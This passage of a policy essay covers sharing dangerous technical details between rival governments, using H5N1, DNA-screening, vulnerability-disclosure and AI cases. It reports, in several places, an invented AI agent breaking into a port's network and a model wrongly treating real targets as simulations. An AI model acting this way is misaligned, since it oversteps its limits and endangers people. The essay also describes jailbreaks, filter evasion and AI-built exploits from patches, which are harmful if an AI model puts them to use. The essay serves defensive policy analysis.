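The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections.

The majority concluded that neither paper would allow misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence from the field also suggested that knowing the specific mutations could help surveillance. Members worried that foreign partners would see the United States as withholding useful health information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone build a dangerous virus. They also doubted the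 benefits, since H5N1 might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread.

The board reversed its position after reviewing revised papers with new information, which NSABB (2012) said had changed its assessment of the risks and benefits. The reversal alone therefore doesn't prove that redaction fails. The board also said that details enabling a virus both highly lethal and airborne should stay out of Fouchier's paper. But when it asked about the private channel at the March meeting, it learned that officials had still not found a workable one, so any details withheld from the public would have been withheld from everyone.

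The US health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the board's advice on 20 April. Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated the manuscript as technology covered by the European Union's controls on dual-use exports. He objected but applied for a licence and received one later that month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

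Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to establish that the paper had never needed a licence. A Dutch district court ruled for the government in 2013, finding that the exemptions for basic research and public information did not apply. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question. An official planning a warning may therefore face a veto from a second government. If A's developer kept its logs or employed its investigators in an allied country, that country's export rules could delay the release of the technical details after A had approved them.

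### The Paraphrase Project

A more recent case went better. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders, mostly for similarity to known sequences, so that nobody can simply buy the genetic instructions for a known toxin. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that orders for them might pass this screening. They called the work the Paraphrase Project because they used the tools to change a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its structure.

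The researchers first generated thousands of variants of the poison ricin on a computer. They said on a Microsoft podcast that the variants passed the screening software at two major DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. A White House biosecurity official called this the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, borrowing the term for a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

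The first patches took a week or two. The team then extended the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins) and predicted the structures of roughly 70,000 variants. Before the patches, some screening tools flagged almost none of the variants most likely to work. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025) reports that the patches greatly improved detection of these variants. Because the team relied on computer predictions, the results cannot show how many of the redesigned proteins would have been toxic.

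The researchers kept the discovery within a small group while they worked on the patches. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists 12 contributors from eight organisations, including screening companies and defence contractors. Around July 2024, they shared the flaw and the fixes with the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA companies that now has more than 40 members in 10 countries. They released a preprint that December with many details missing.

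### How the sensitive data reached other researchers

Deciding what to publish took far longer than fixing the flaw. Some experts urged the team to disclose everything so that others could build defences, and some wanted almost nothing released. When the researchers submitted a redacted paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the missing details. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft said the team spent one and a half to nearly two years working out how to release the information.

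The team solved this by placing the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. It asked what a malicious reader could do with each item that they could not already do with public tools. This let it publish more than it had in the preprint and divide the rest into three tiers of sensitivity. One tier contained the redesigned sequences, another added whether the screening tools had caught them, and the most sensitive contained the software for producing and testing them.

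Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how researchers get access. They give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can challenge them. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also paid for an endowment to keep the programme running. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS described the system in 2025 as a pilot, so more is known about its design than about how well it prevents leaks.

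Several things made this easier than the H5N1 plan. DNA companies could install the patches without seeing the most dangerous data, whereas flu laboratories needed the genetic details. The companies could also receive the patches through an existing consortium. By the time researchers could apply for the withheld data, the patches had made it less useful to an attacker. A private non-profit held the files, so nobody could demand them from it under the US Freedom of Information Act.

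The team also had time, because although a flaw in DNA screening is urgent, no outbreak was forcing health officials to decide within weeks. An AI incident may leave officials only hours, so they could adopt IBBIS's tiers and agreements but would have to prepare them beforehand.

### Would the system admit a rival government?

Microsoft mentions no ban on particular nationalities in its public descriptions of the system. A Chinese academic with a recognised university post and a relevant project could plausibly gain access. A foreign defence ministry would find it much harder to convince the committee that it was a legitimate researcher.

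Even the academic's application would be hard to judge. A confidentiality agreement binds the person who signs it, but gives IBBIS little protection if that person's government orders them to hand over the data. The committee would have to treat disclosure to the academic as possible disclosure to the state.

American rules for some government-held research data exclude rivals. BSI Systems, which sells software for managing access to such data, advertises that its product automatically rejects users from "Countries of Concern", a category that includes China under NIH policy. This exclusion is simple to apply, but it would be useless for an incident channel meant to inform one of those countries. Managed access admits people the holder has reason to trust, whereas a notification between rivals has to help a government the sender does not trust.

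### The proposals of 2026

Newer proposals aim to make managed access routine in biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four risk levels for AI models trained on biological data. Anyone could download models at the lowest level. For models at the highest level, the developer would check the user's identity, scientific background and specific project, and the user could not pass the model on.

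They also recommend letting people use a model through an online interface instead of giving them a copy. The developer can then watch for suspicious requests and withdraw access, which it cannot do after someone has downloaded the model. This partly addresses the problem of onward sharing that made the H5N1 plan fail. But it has a serious drawback between rivals, because if B had to submit its port's logs to a service run by A, A would learn about B's network. B might prefer to go without the help.

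Another proposal, *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) by Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues, would control the data used to train such models. It has five levels and concentrates on new data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Two biological models performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left out certain viral data, which is some evidence that controlling data could work. But according to the paper, access controls could clash with the need to share data quickly during an outbreak, much as they did in 2012.

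The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) wants the US government to build the infrastructure itself, and recommends a pilot programme created by Congress and a standard agreement for using biological data. A common agreement could have saved time in 2012, when officials had nothing ready for recipients to sign. But EBRC also presents its plan as a way to strengthen America's position in biotechnology, and argues that the country must avoid creating "a national security data liability". Chinese officials would probably not be given access to a system built for that purpose.

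Deciding who counts as legitimate is a problem for all of these proposals. Carter and Butchello warn that the usual checks favour people at wealthy, established institutions and can exclude capable researchers elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries. An incident channel could avoid some of this by naming recipients in advance by their job, such as the head of a national computer emergency team.

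### When withholding a method works

Withholding a method works best when the recipient can protect itself without knowing it, as B can by disconnecting QuayDesk. If B's technicians could find the intruder only by understanding the attack, A would face the same problem as the flu researchers, and a redacted warning might be almost worthless.

The method also has to be hard to reconstruct. If A names QuayDesk, a skilled attacker will know where to look, and an AI agent has already found the flaw. Leaving out the explanation may therefore gain A only a few days, though that could still be worthwhile if the vendor is working on a fix. A would gain much less from hiding a familiar trick, such as creating fake accounts to put pressure on a software maintainer.

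The board's four criteria from November 2012 help identify methods that deserve this treatment: misuse could cause substantial harm, it could happen soon, defences are inadequate, and an attacker would need little else. The board did not require a method to meet all four. The QuayDesk method probably does, because a working attack could endanger people near the cranes and no fix exists. Once customers have installed a fix, the case for secrecy becomes much weaker.

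Before A removes the details from the warning, it should have a lawful way to reach anyone who may still need the full method. In the port case, that is mainly the vendor, which has to repair the software. Sending the method to one company under an existing agreement is far easier than sending it to every flu laboratory in the world. If B's emergency team also needs it, A will have to decide whether helping the team is worth the risk that B's hackers will read it too.

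## Timing disclosure: lessons from software vulnerabilities

In the invented port case, A plans to send the full method to QuayDesk's vendor but must still decide when to tell the program's other customers about the flaw. People who find software flaws often face this problem, and many follow a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the product's maker in private and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. The routine works best when everyone who hears early wants the flaw fixed, but when rival states are involved, some of those who hear early may prefer to exploit the flaw.

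### From private report to publication

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, published by CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the usual order of events. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as a national computer emergency team if the vendor needs help or can't be reached. The vendor checks that the flaw is real, decides how urgent it is, and develops and tests a fix. During this time, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret, which is called an embargo. The vendor and the finder then publish an advisory, and customers are protected only once they install the fix.

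CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA and British, Dutch and Japanese bodies, advises vendors to acknowledge a vulnerability report within a set time, such as two to three business days. It also advises them to keep these reports away from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or leak them. This advice is probably relevant to AI incidents too, since Australian officials found OpenAI's Medicare warning in an inbox they checked once a day.

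The vendor usually proposes the deadline in a published policy, and the finder can negotiate. TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* points out that the joint guidance does not set a single deadline. A finder who loses patience can publish anyway. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* accepts that this can be a valid choice, though vendors may be less willing to work with that finder again. Without the threat of publication, a slow vendor could leave its customers exposed indefinitely. Attackers may also find the flaw independently, so a long embargo doesn't necessarily reduce the risk.

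A legal deadline can also cause problems. When China drafted a rule in 2019 that gave companies 90 days to develop a remedy, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2019) objected that mandatory timelines would make it harder to deliver stable repairs. It was especially worried about hardware, where several manufacturers may have to work on the same flaw.

A flaw that affects many vendors is much harder to keep secret, because each additional participant can leak it, even by accident. The first vendor to publish also exposes the customers of all the others, so the vendors have to agree on a date, and the slowest one tends to set it. According to PortSwigger, earlier guidelines from FIRST, an international body of incident response teams, had mainly covered one finder dealing with one vendor, and FIRST updated them to cover larger groups. If the vendors are in several countries, someone also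 has to decide which governments to tell before the public.

### Who heard first about Meltdown and Spectre

Intel made that decision in 2017, after a Google researcher found flaws in its processors that could let an attacker steal data from cloud computers. Intel planned to announce the flaws, called Meltdown and Spectre, on 9 January 2018, but they became widely known six days early. Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Intel had told a small group of large customers but not the American government.

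The Chinese computer maker Lenovo confirmed it was in the group. An official at the Department of Homeland Security said staff there had learned of the flaws from the news, and the White House's cybersecurity chief said the NSA hadn't known either. The claim that Intel told Alibaba is less certain because it rests on one unnamed source.

Nobody has shown that the Chinese government learned of the flaws early. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, called it a "near certainty", reasoning that the Chinese authorities routinely monitor such communications. Alibaba called any suggestion that it had passed on the information "speculative and baseless", and security researchers had no evidence of misuse.

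Intel had a good technical reason to tell Lenovo, which had to prepare its computers for the fix. But leaving out the American government led to inconsistent public advice. The department's emergency team first linked to advice that only replacing the processor would fully remove the flaws, and later told people to install patches instead. Intel said it had meant to brief the government before the planned announcement. An official in A should not leave such a briefing until last, because an early leak could force A's own emergency team to advise the public about a flaw it has only just heard of.

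### China's two-day rule

In September 2021, China began requiring newly discovered flaws to be reported to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still lists this requirement. According to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, researchers may not publish details before the vendor has had a reasonable chance to fix the flaw, unless the ministry agrees, and may not publish tools for exploiting it. The rules also bar them from giving the details to anyone overseas except the product's provider.

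The limits on early publication resemble ordinary coordinated disclosure, and the important difference is the compulsory report to the state. The ban on telling overseas parties other than the vendor also matters for an incident channel. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American port, the company could explain the flaw to the American vendor but apparently not to CISA, so the Chinese government would have to pass on the technical details.

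*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traced where the reports go. The regulation requires the ministry to share them with the police ministry and CNCERT/CC, China's national emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. A flaw reported for repair can therefore reach that service before a patch exists.

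The evidence that Chinese spies use these reports is more circumstantial. Cary and Del Rosso cite a 2017 analysis of a different database, one run by the Ministry of State Security. The analysis found that the ministry had probably passed serious flaws to its hackers and delayed publishing them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups had increased their use of previously unknown flaws, and called this a "likely" result of the new rule. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states without qualification that the security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

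The effect on repairs is also uncertain. CNCERT/CC keeps a database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as factory machinery. It published a few hundred entries a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso take this as a sign that the ministry isn't passing reports to manufacturers. One foreign company told them it was submitting its own flaws and receiving nothing back. They accept, though, that the system could improve China's defences if security companies can use the reports to detect attacks before a patch is available.

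This rule could defeat A's plan to send the method only to the vendor. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their own products. If B had the same law and QuayDesk's vendor did business there, the vendor would have two days to give B's government everything A had left out of its warning. Cary and Del Rosso cite figures for American and many foreign products showing that vendors took about nine days to patch a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. At that pace, B could have the method for a week before customers had a fix.

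### Alibaba and the Log4j report

The best-known test of the Chinese rule came within three months. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of products, and nobody had a complete list of them. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an American government inquiry, someone else made the flaw public before Apache had released an upgrade. One American government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks.

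Chinese regulators then suspended an information-sharing partnership on cyber threats with Alibaba Cloud for six months, according to state-backed media reports cited in Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021). The ministry said it had heard about the flaw from a third party, not from Alibaba. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Concedes It Was Slow to Report Software Bug* (2021) reports that the company said it had followed industry practice and hadn't at first understood how severe the flaw was.

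The reported complaint against Alibaba was that it had failed to tell the ministry promptly, not that it had told Americans. The rule allows a finder to tell the product's provider. The official basis for the penalty remains unclear. *MIIT suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner* (Ma, 2021), published by the state newspaper China Daily, relied on anonymous sources. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no public official explanation, and the Chinese government did not answer the board's question about a sanction.

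The board worried that the reports would discourage researchers in China from telling vendors about flaws at all. A warning from a rival could put a private recipient under similar pressure. If A sent the warning only to an engineer at B's port, the engineer might have two days to pass it on and might reasonably fear the consequences of receiving it. A can avoid this by sending the warning to B's national emergency team at the same time.

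### Microsoft's early warnings after the SharePoint attacks

The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies around the world early details of flaws in Microsoft products so they can prepare defences for their customers. In July 2025, hackers attacked organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to two Chinese state groups and others to a third China-based group, which used the flaws to spread ransomware.

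Microsoft investigated whether a leak had made the attacks possible. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that in the same month, Microsoft limited the early warnings it gives to participants in countries where companies must report flaws to their governments. About a dozen Chinese companies belong to the programme. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that they will now receive "a more general written description" at the same time as the patch. They will no longer get proof-of-concept code, which shows that an attack works and can help someone carry it out.

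The attacks and the new restrictions are well documented, but the leak is only suspected, and Chinese hackers could have learned about the flaws another way. Digital Watch's *Microsoft limits certain companies’ access to the SharePoint early warning system* reports that Microsoft did not say which companies were affected and that Beijing denied involvement in the hacking.

Microsoft's new policy is a sensible compromise for flaws that already have a patch. It is based on a country's reporting law, not suspicion of a particular company, and Chinese partners still receive something useful. But they lose their head start, so their customers may get protection later. In the port case, A couldn't use the same timing, because waiting for the patch would leave the port's managers unaware of an intrusion that had already happened.

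### When a government would rather keep the flaw

Governments also collect flaws for their own spying and military operations. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, weighing the public benefit of a repair against the flaw's intelligence or military value. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, describes the American process as generally favouring disclosure and China's system as feeding flaws directly to the state.

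A preference for disclosure still allows exceptions, and a request to warn a rival could create a strong case for one. Suppose A's intelligence service had used the QuayDesk flaw to get the port operator's emails. If B disconnected the program, A would lose its access to the port, and a patch would also close the flaw everywhere else A was using it. The service would have a reason to argue for delay unrelated to the safety of the people under the cranes.

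Secrecy would probably not preserve that access for long, because the developer's agent has already left traces on 40 machines. If B found those traces first, it might also find A's spies and conclude that the whole intrusion was deliberate. A should let the service explain what it would lose, but someone outside the service should make the decision within hours.

The United States recently changed who handles flaws that AI finds. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reports that Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury Secretary to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate their repair, in consultation with officials including the director of the NSA. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, so his department could in principle warn Beijing about a new flaw. The NSA's role could also bring the conflict over keeping flaws secret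 into the clearinghouse. The security company Rapid7 has called for updating the equities process as part of a wider policy on AI-found flaws.

### How much time an embargo still buys

Attackers are moving faster, though it isn't clear how much of this is due to AI. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that, according to the security company VulnCheck, the average time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

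VulnCheck also identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI in those six months. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws. These figures are little evidence of whether AI helps attackers exploit flaws they already know about. They also cover only the first months of the largest AI search programmes, which started in April and May.

The number of flaws is also rising quickly. Vendors and researchers published 48,171 in 2025, and one forecast for 2026 is about 70,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Microsoft's monthly security update in July 2026 covered 622 flaws, three times the record it set in June. One AI model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and more than 99 percent of them were still unpatched when its developer announced the results,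 according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy.

Judging by these numbers, an embargo now seems to protect a secret for less time. If one laboratory's model can find a flaw, a rival's model may soon find it too, perhaps while the vendor still has a long queue of repairs. Customers also have to install the patch quickly once it is out. In a June 2026 directive, CISA warned federal agencies that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attempted attack, according to Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules*. CISA also tells agencies to check for intruders before they patch, because a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. B's port would likewise need to check its 40 machines before patching them.

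### A timetable for QuayDesk

QuayDesk is a fairly ordinary case for coordinated disclosure, since it has one vendor and a flaw that the vendor can repair. A could use this invented timetable:

| When | Who hears | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The vendor | The full method, with a phone call to make sure someone reads it |
| Day 0 | B's emergency team and the port operator | The tearline, with advice to disconnect QuayDesk |
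| Day 0 | Emergency teams in A and its allies | The same facts about the flaw, and the date of the next notice |
| Day 3 | All QuayDesk customers | Advice to restrict the program, without the method |
| When the fix is ready | The public | The fix and a short advisory |
| Day 14, if there is still no fix | The public | A warning to stop using the program |

The early notice to customers departs from the usual embargo. B's hackers will know from the first day that QuayDesk has a serious flaw, so other customers shouldn't have to wait two weeks to learn this. The notice will also attract attackers who hadn't heard of the flaw, so A gives the vendor three days to start work first. If anyone else uses the flaw in the meantime, A should warn all customers immediately.

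The developer may be reluctant to contact the vendor. CISA's joint guidance encourages vendors to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. But it also suggests that vendors forbid researchers to change systems or copy data, and an agent that spread through a port's network would probably have broken such rules. A's emergency team could send the report on the developer's behalf, so that a dispute over liability wouldn't delay the repair.

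### Incidents with nothing to patch

Coordinated disclosure is much less useful when the fault lies in an AI model's behaviour. Claude Mythos 5, for example, often concluded on invalid grounds that its real targets were simulated. The developer can't stop this by correcting a line of code. It can retrain the model, add filters or restrict the model's internet access, but it may not be able to show that the tendency has gone. A rival's models may have the same tendency, and the first developer can't repair those.

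The remaining option is to withdraw the model. In June 2026, the American government made Anthropic take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record. Withdrawal is fast, but everyone who depends on the model loses access to it. It also doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

A model that runs on its developer's computers is in one respect easier to repair than ordinary software, because the developer can add a safeguard for every user at once, without waiting for customers to install it. Another issue of *Policy Pulse* describes a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that took experts six hours to develop. It estimates that one such finding in a leading model can affect hundreds of millions of people and services that use the model through other products. No embargo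 could include them all, so the developer would have to protect most of them before they knew about the problem.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting the disclosure process for software vulnerabilities to dangerous AI capabilities. Whoever discovered such a capability would report it to a coordinator in the American government, which would alert the agencies best placed to protect the public. This would give defenders time to prepare even if nobody could remove the capability from the model. But O'Brien and colleagues found no one clearly responsible for risks such as deceptive or autonomous models, and they designed the system for American agencies and companies. Opening it to a rival would mean telling that rival what the newest American models can do.

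An embargo also makes sense only if everyone has time to wait. CERT/CC considers an embargo "effectively moot" once attackers are using the flaw, and an AI agent that is still active abroad is just as urgent from the start. If A's developer had not yet stopped the agent, B would need to disconnect QuayDesk before the vendor had confirmed the flaw, and A would have little reason to make other customers wait three days for the same advice.

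## Sharing fixes and detection tools instead of mechanisms

In the invented port case, the port operator can disconnect QuayDesk without learning how the agent got in. Similarly, a defensive artifact, such as a patch, a list of warning signs or the DNA companies' updated screening software, lets a recipient protect itself without being told how the attack or failure works. But an artifact that stops an attack has to contain some information about it, and a skilled reader may be able to work out the method.

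### What each artifact protects and reveals

A patch closes a flaw to every attacker, including those the sender knows nothing about. It keeps working as long as the software stays in use, but it reveals more about the flaw than most other artifacts.

**Indicators of compromise** are traces of a known intrusion, such as the internet addresses an intruder used and the fingerprints of files it left behind. A file's fingerprint is a short code computed from its contents that lets investigators search for the file without having a copy. Indicators reveal little about the flaw the intruder exploited, though a long list shows how much the sender recorded. They quickly become outdated because an attacker can change an address or a file in minutes. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, an annual review by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, warns defenders not to rely on them alone.

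Stale addresses are less of a problem once the intrusion is over, because the victim's old logs will still contain them. But many organisations delete logs after 90 days. OpenAI warned Australia about the Medicare intrusion after about 12 weeks, so an agency with a 90-day limit would have had roughly a week to save its earliest records.

**Detection rules** describe suspicious behaviour for security software to look for, such as a booking program suddenly creating administrator accounts. They stay useful longer than fingerprints because an attacker has to change tactics to avoid them. That especially helps against an AI agent, which may write different code each time it runs. However, an attacker who sees a rule learns what to avoid, and a rule that matches a single attack very closely can reveal how that attack works.

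**Input filters** block dangerous requests before they reach a program or an AI model. They can protect a system that has no patch yet, but attackers may get past them by rewording the request. Anyone with a copy of the filter can also test new wordings in private until one gets through.

**Lists of accounts or keys to revoke** let the owner stop an intruder from returning with stolen passwords or digital keys. They are urgent because a stolen key works until someone cancels it. Once the owner has cancelled everything on a list, it is no longer useful. The sender should identify each key without including the key itself, because anyone who intercepted the list could use the keys to break in. The list also shows which accounts the intruder reached.

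**Safe settings** limit the damage an attacker can do, for instance by cutting a program off from the internet or requiring a second proof of identity at login. They become outdated slowly and, if they are general enough, reveal almost nothing about a particular flaw. Their main disadvantage is that they can disrupt the recipient's work. A port that disconnects its booking program, for example, may have to take bookings by phone.

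### Why a patch points to the flaw

An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch to work out what the old version did wrong. Security researchers call this patch diffing. If the new version of a booking program limits the length of a customer's name and the old one didn't, the attacker knows to try a very long name.

This used to be slow, specialised work. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. Public attack code for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, appeared about two weeks after the patch.

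*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much faster AI models can turn a security patch into a working attack. Several Anthropic models were given 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs code from websites. The strongest, Claude Mythos Preview, triggered 14 of the flaws and turned eight into working attacks. It finished one attack in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The models saw the changed code but not the public advisory or the original bug report, so a vendor gains little by describing a patch vaguely.

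Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published these code changes a median of 19 days before users received the update. An attacker with Mythos Preview could therefore have had a working attack more than two weeks before most users could install the fix.

Closed software was harder but gave similar results. Xiao and colleagues tested the models on 21 patched flaws in the core of Windows, giving them the compiled program but not the source code. Mythos Preview built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. It would have finished all eight before any device using Windows Autopatch, one of Microsoft's faster update services, had received the patches.

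These were laboratory tests, and a real attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. The best model available to the public in June 2026 built only two of the Firefox attacks and none of the Windows ones, but developers have released stronger models since.

### How quickly real attacks follow

Measurements of how quickly real attacks occur differ widely because they use different start and end points. Attackers are fastest when code demonstrating the attack is already public. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found attacks within 48 hours for 91 percent of flaws with such code, the fastest after 35 minutes. The percentage presumably covers only flaws that attackers went on to use, since they ignore most published flaws. Even so, it is a strong argument against putting demonstration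 code in a warning.

The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). For high-severity flaws, exploitation began within three days on average. AI appeared in only 8 percent of the incidents Rapid7 tracked (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*), so it may not be the main reason for the speed, although investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used it.

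The 80-day median in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is much longer, probably because it includes many older flaws that attackers started exploiting late. About 23 percent of the flaws on VulnCheck's list showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication, down from 29 percent in 2025. The number attacked within a month stayed at roughly 200, even as the total number of published flaws rose.

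According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Mandiant's average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks now begin on average a week before a patch exists. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can heavily skew this average, so it doesn't mean that every patch arrives too late.

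Defenders are much slower. The rating agency Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Xiao and colleagues expect industrial control systems to be among the most exposed, because their operators can often install updates only during fixed maintenance periods. A port's crane controls could easily be in this position. Releasing a patch may put such a recipient in more danger for several weeks, so safe settings are the better first protection.

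### Artifacts for an AI model's behaviour

If an AI model misbehaves without anyone breaking in, there may be no file to fingerprint or address to block, but developers can still share other information. Leading AI companies already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) list three categories: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as signs of an attempt to steal or manipulate a model, and dangerous capabilities. The slides include no results, so it is hard to judge how well the exchange works.

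Filters are the closest equivalent to a software patch for jailbreaks. A developer could send another company a filter that recognises a family of jailbreaks, but a filter that works on one model may miss attacks on another. Sending the jailbreaks themselves would let the recipient build a better filter, but it would also reveal how the attacks work.

When a model acts dangerously on its own, the most useful thing to share may be a description of the warning signs. For example, researchers found unfounded reasoning about simulated targets in Claude Mythos 5. A developer in a rival country could search its own agents' records for such reasoning without receiving the model or the hacking exercise. The description would stop being useful if newer models no longer wrote down this reasoning, and it would reveal to the rival a weakness in the sender's model.

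Safe default settings transfer best between laboratories because any laboratory can adopt them without knowing why a particular agent misbehaved. For example, the UK AI Security Institute stopped giving agents internet access by default. A test that reproduces the failure would be more informative, but it could also be used to train models.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a similar choice in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so it was useful to both defenders and attackers. In a compromise described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, but did not release it to the public.

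In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic said it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

People without access to Mythos Preview still benefited from it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, and a Firefox user in Beijing could install those fixes as easily as one in Boston. A government could likewise use a secret tool to find flaws in software that a rival's hospitals rely on, then report the flaws to the vendor without revealing the tool.

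But finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched only 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The number of patches was low partly because many of the reported flaws were still within the usual 90 days for a repair.

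The secrecy also made the results hard to check. Anthropic withheld the details of unpatched flaws to protect users, and Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that outsiders were being asked to trust the company. But outside security firms did most of the checking of 1,752 flaws the model had rated serious. About 91 percent proved to be real, although only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes (fingerprints) of its unpublished reports so that it could later show it hadn't changed them.

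Keeping a tool from a rival strains diplomatic relations. According to *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026), Chinese officials privately feared a powerful American model that they couldn't use. Patches for Chinese users would not remove that fear, because the model could also find flaws that nobody had reported.

A recipient can also lose access without warning to a tool that runs on the sender's computers. For example, a US order in June 2026 cut off foreign users from Anthropic's newer models (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Two weeks later, some "trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 (CNA, 2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*). By contrast, a recipient can keep using a patch or a list of addresses after relations break down.

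A limited release mainly gives people time to prepare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months of June 2026. In October it moved the project's members into a wider programme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

### Sharing the idea of a nuclear lock

During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the ideas behind permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons that open only with the right code. American officials kept their own codes and detailed weapon designs secret, and Soviet engineers didn't need either to build a similar lock.

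The United States did not do the same for China or Pakistan, and fear of higher readiness in Pakistan was only part of the reason. RAND argues that the Soviet case worked partly because specialists from the two countries had a history of contact, and that the lack of such contact impeded sharing with China and Pakistan even though circumstances tended to favour it.

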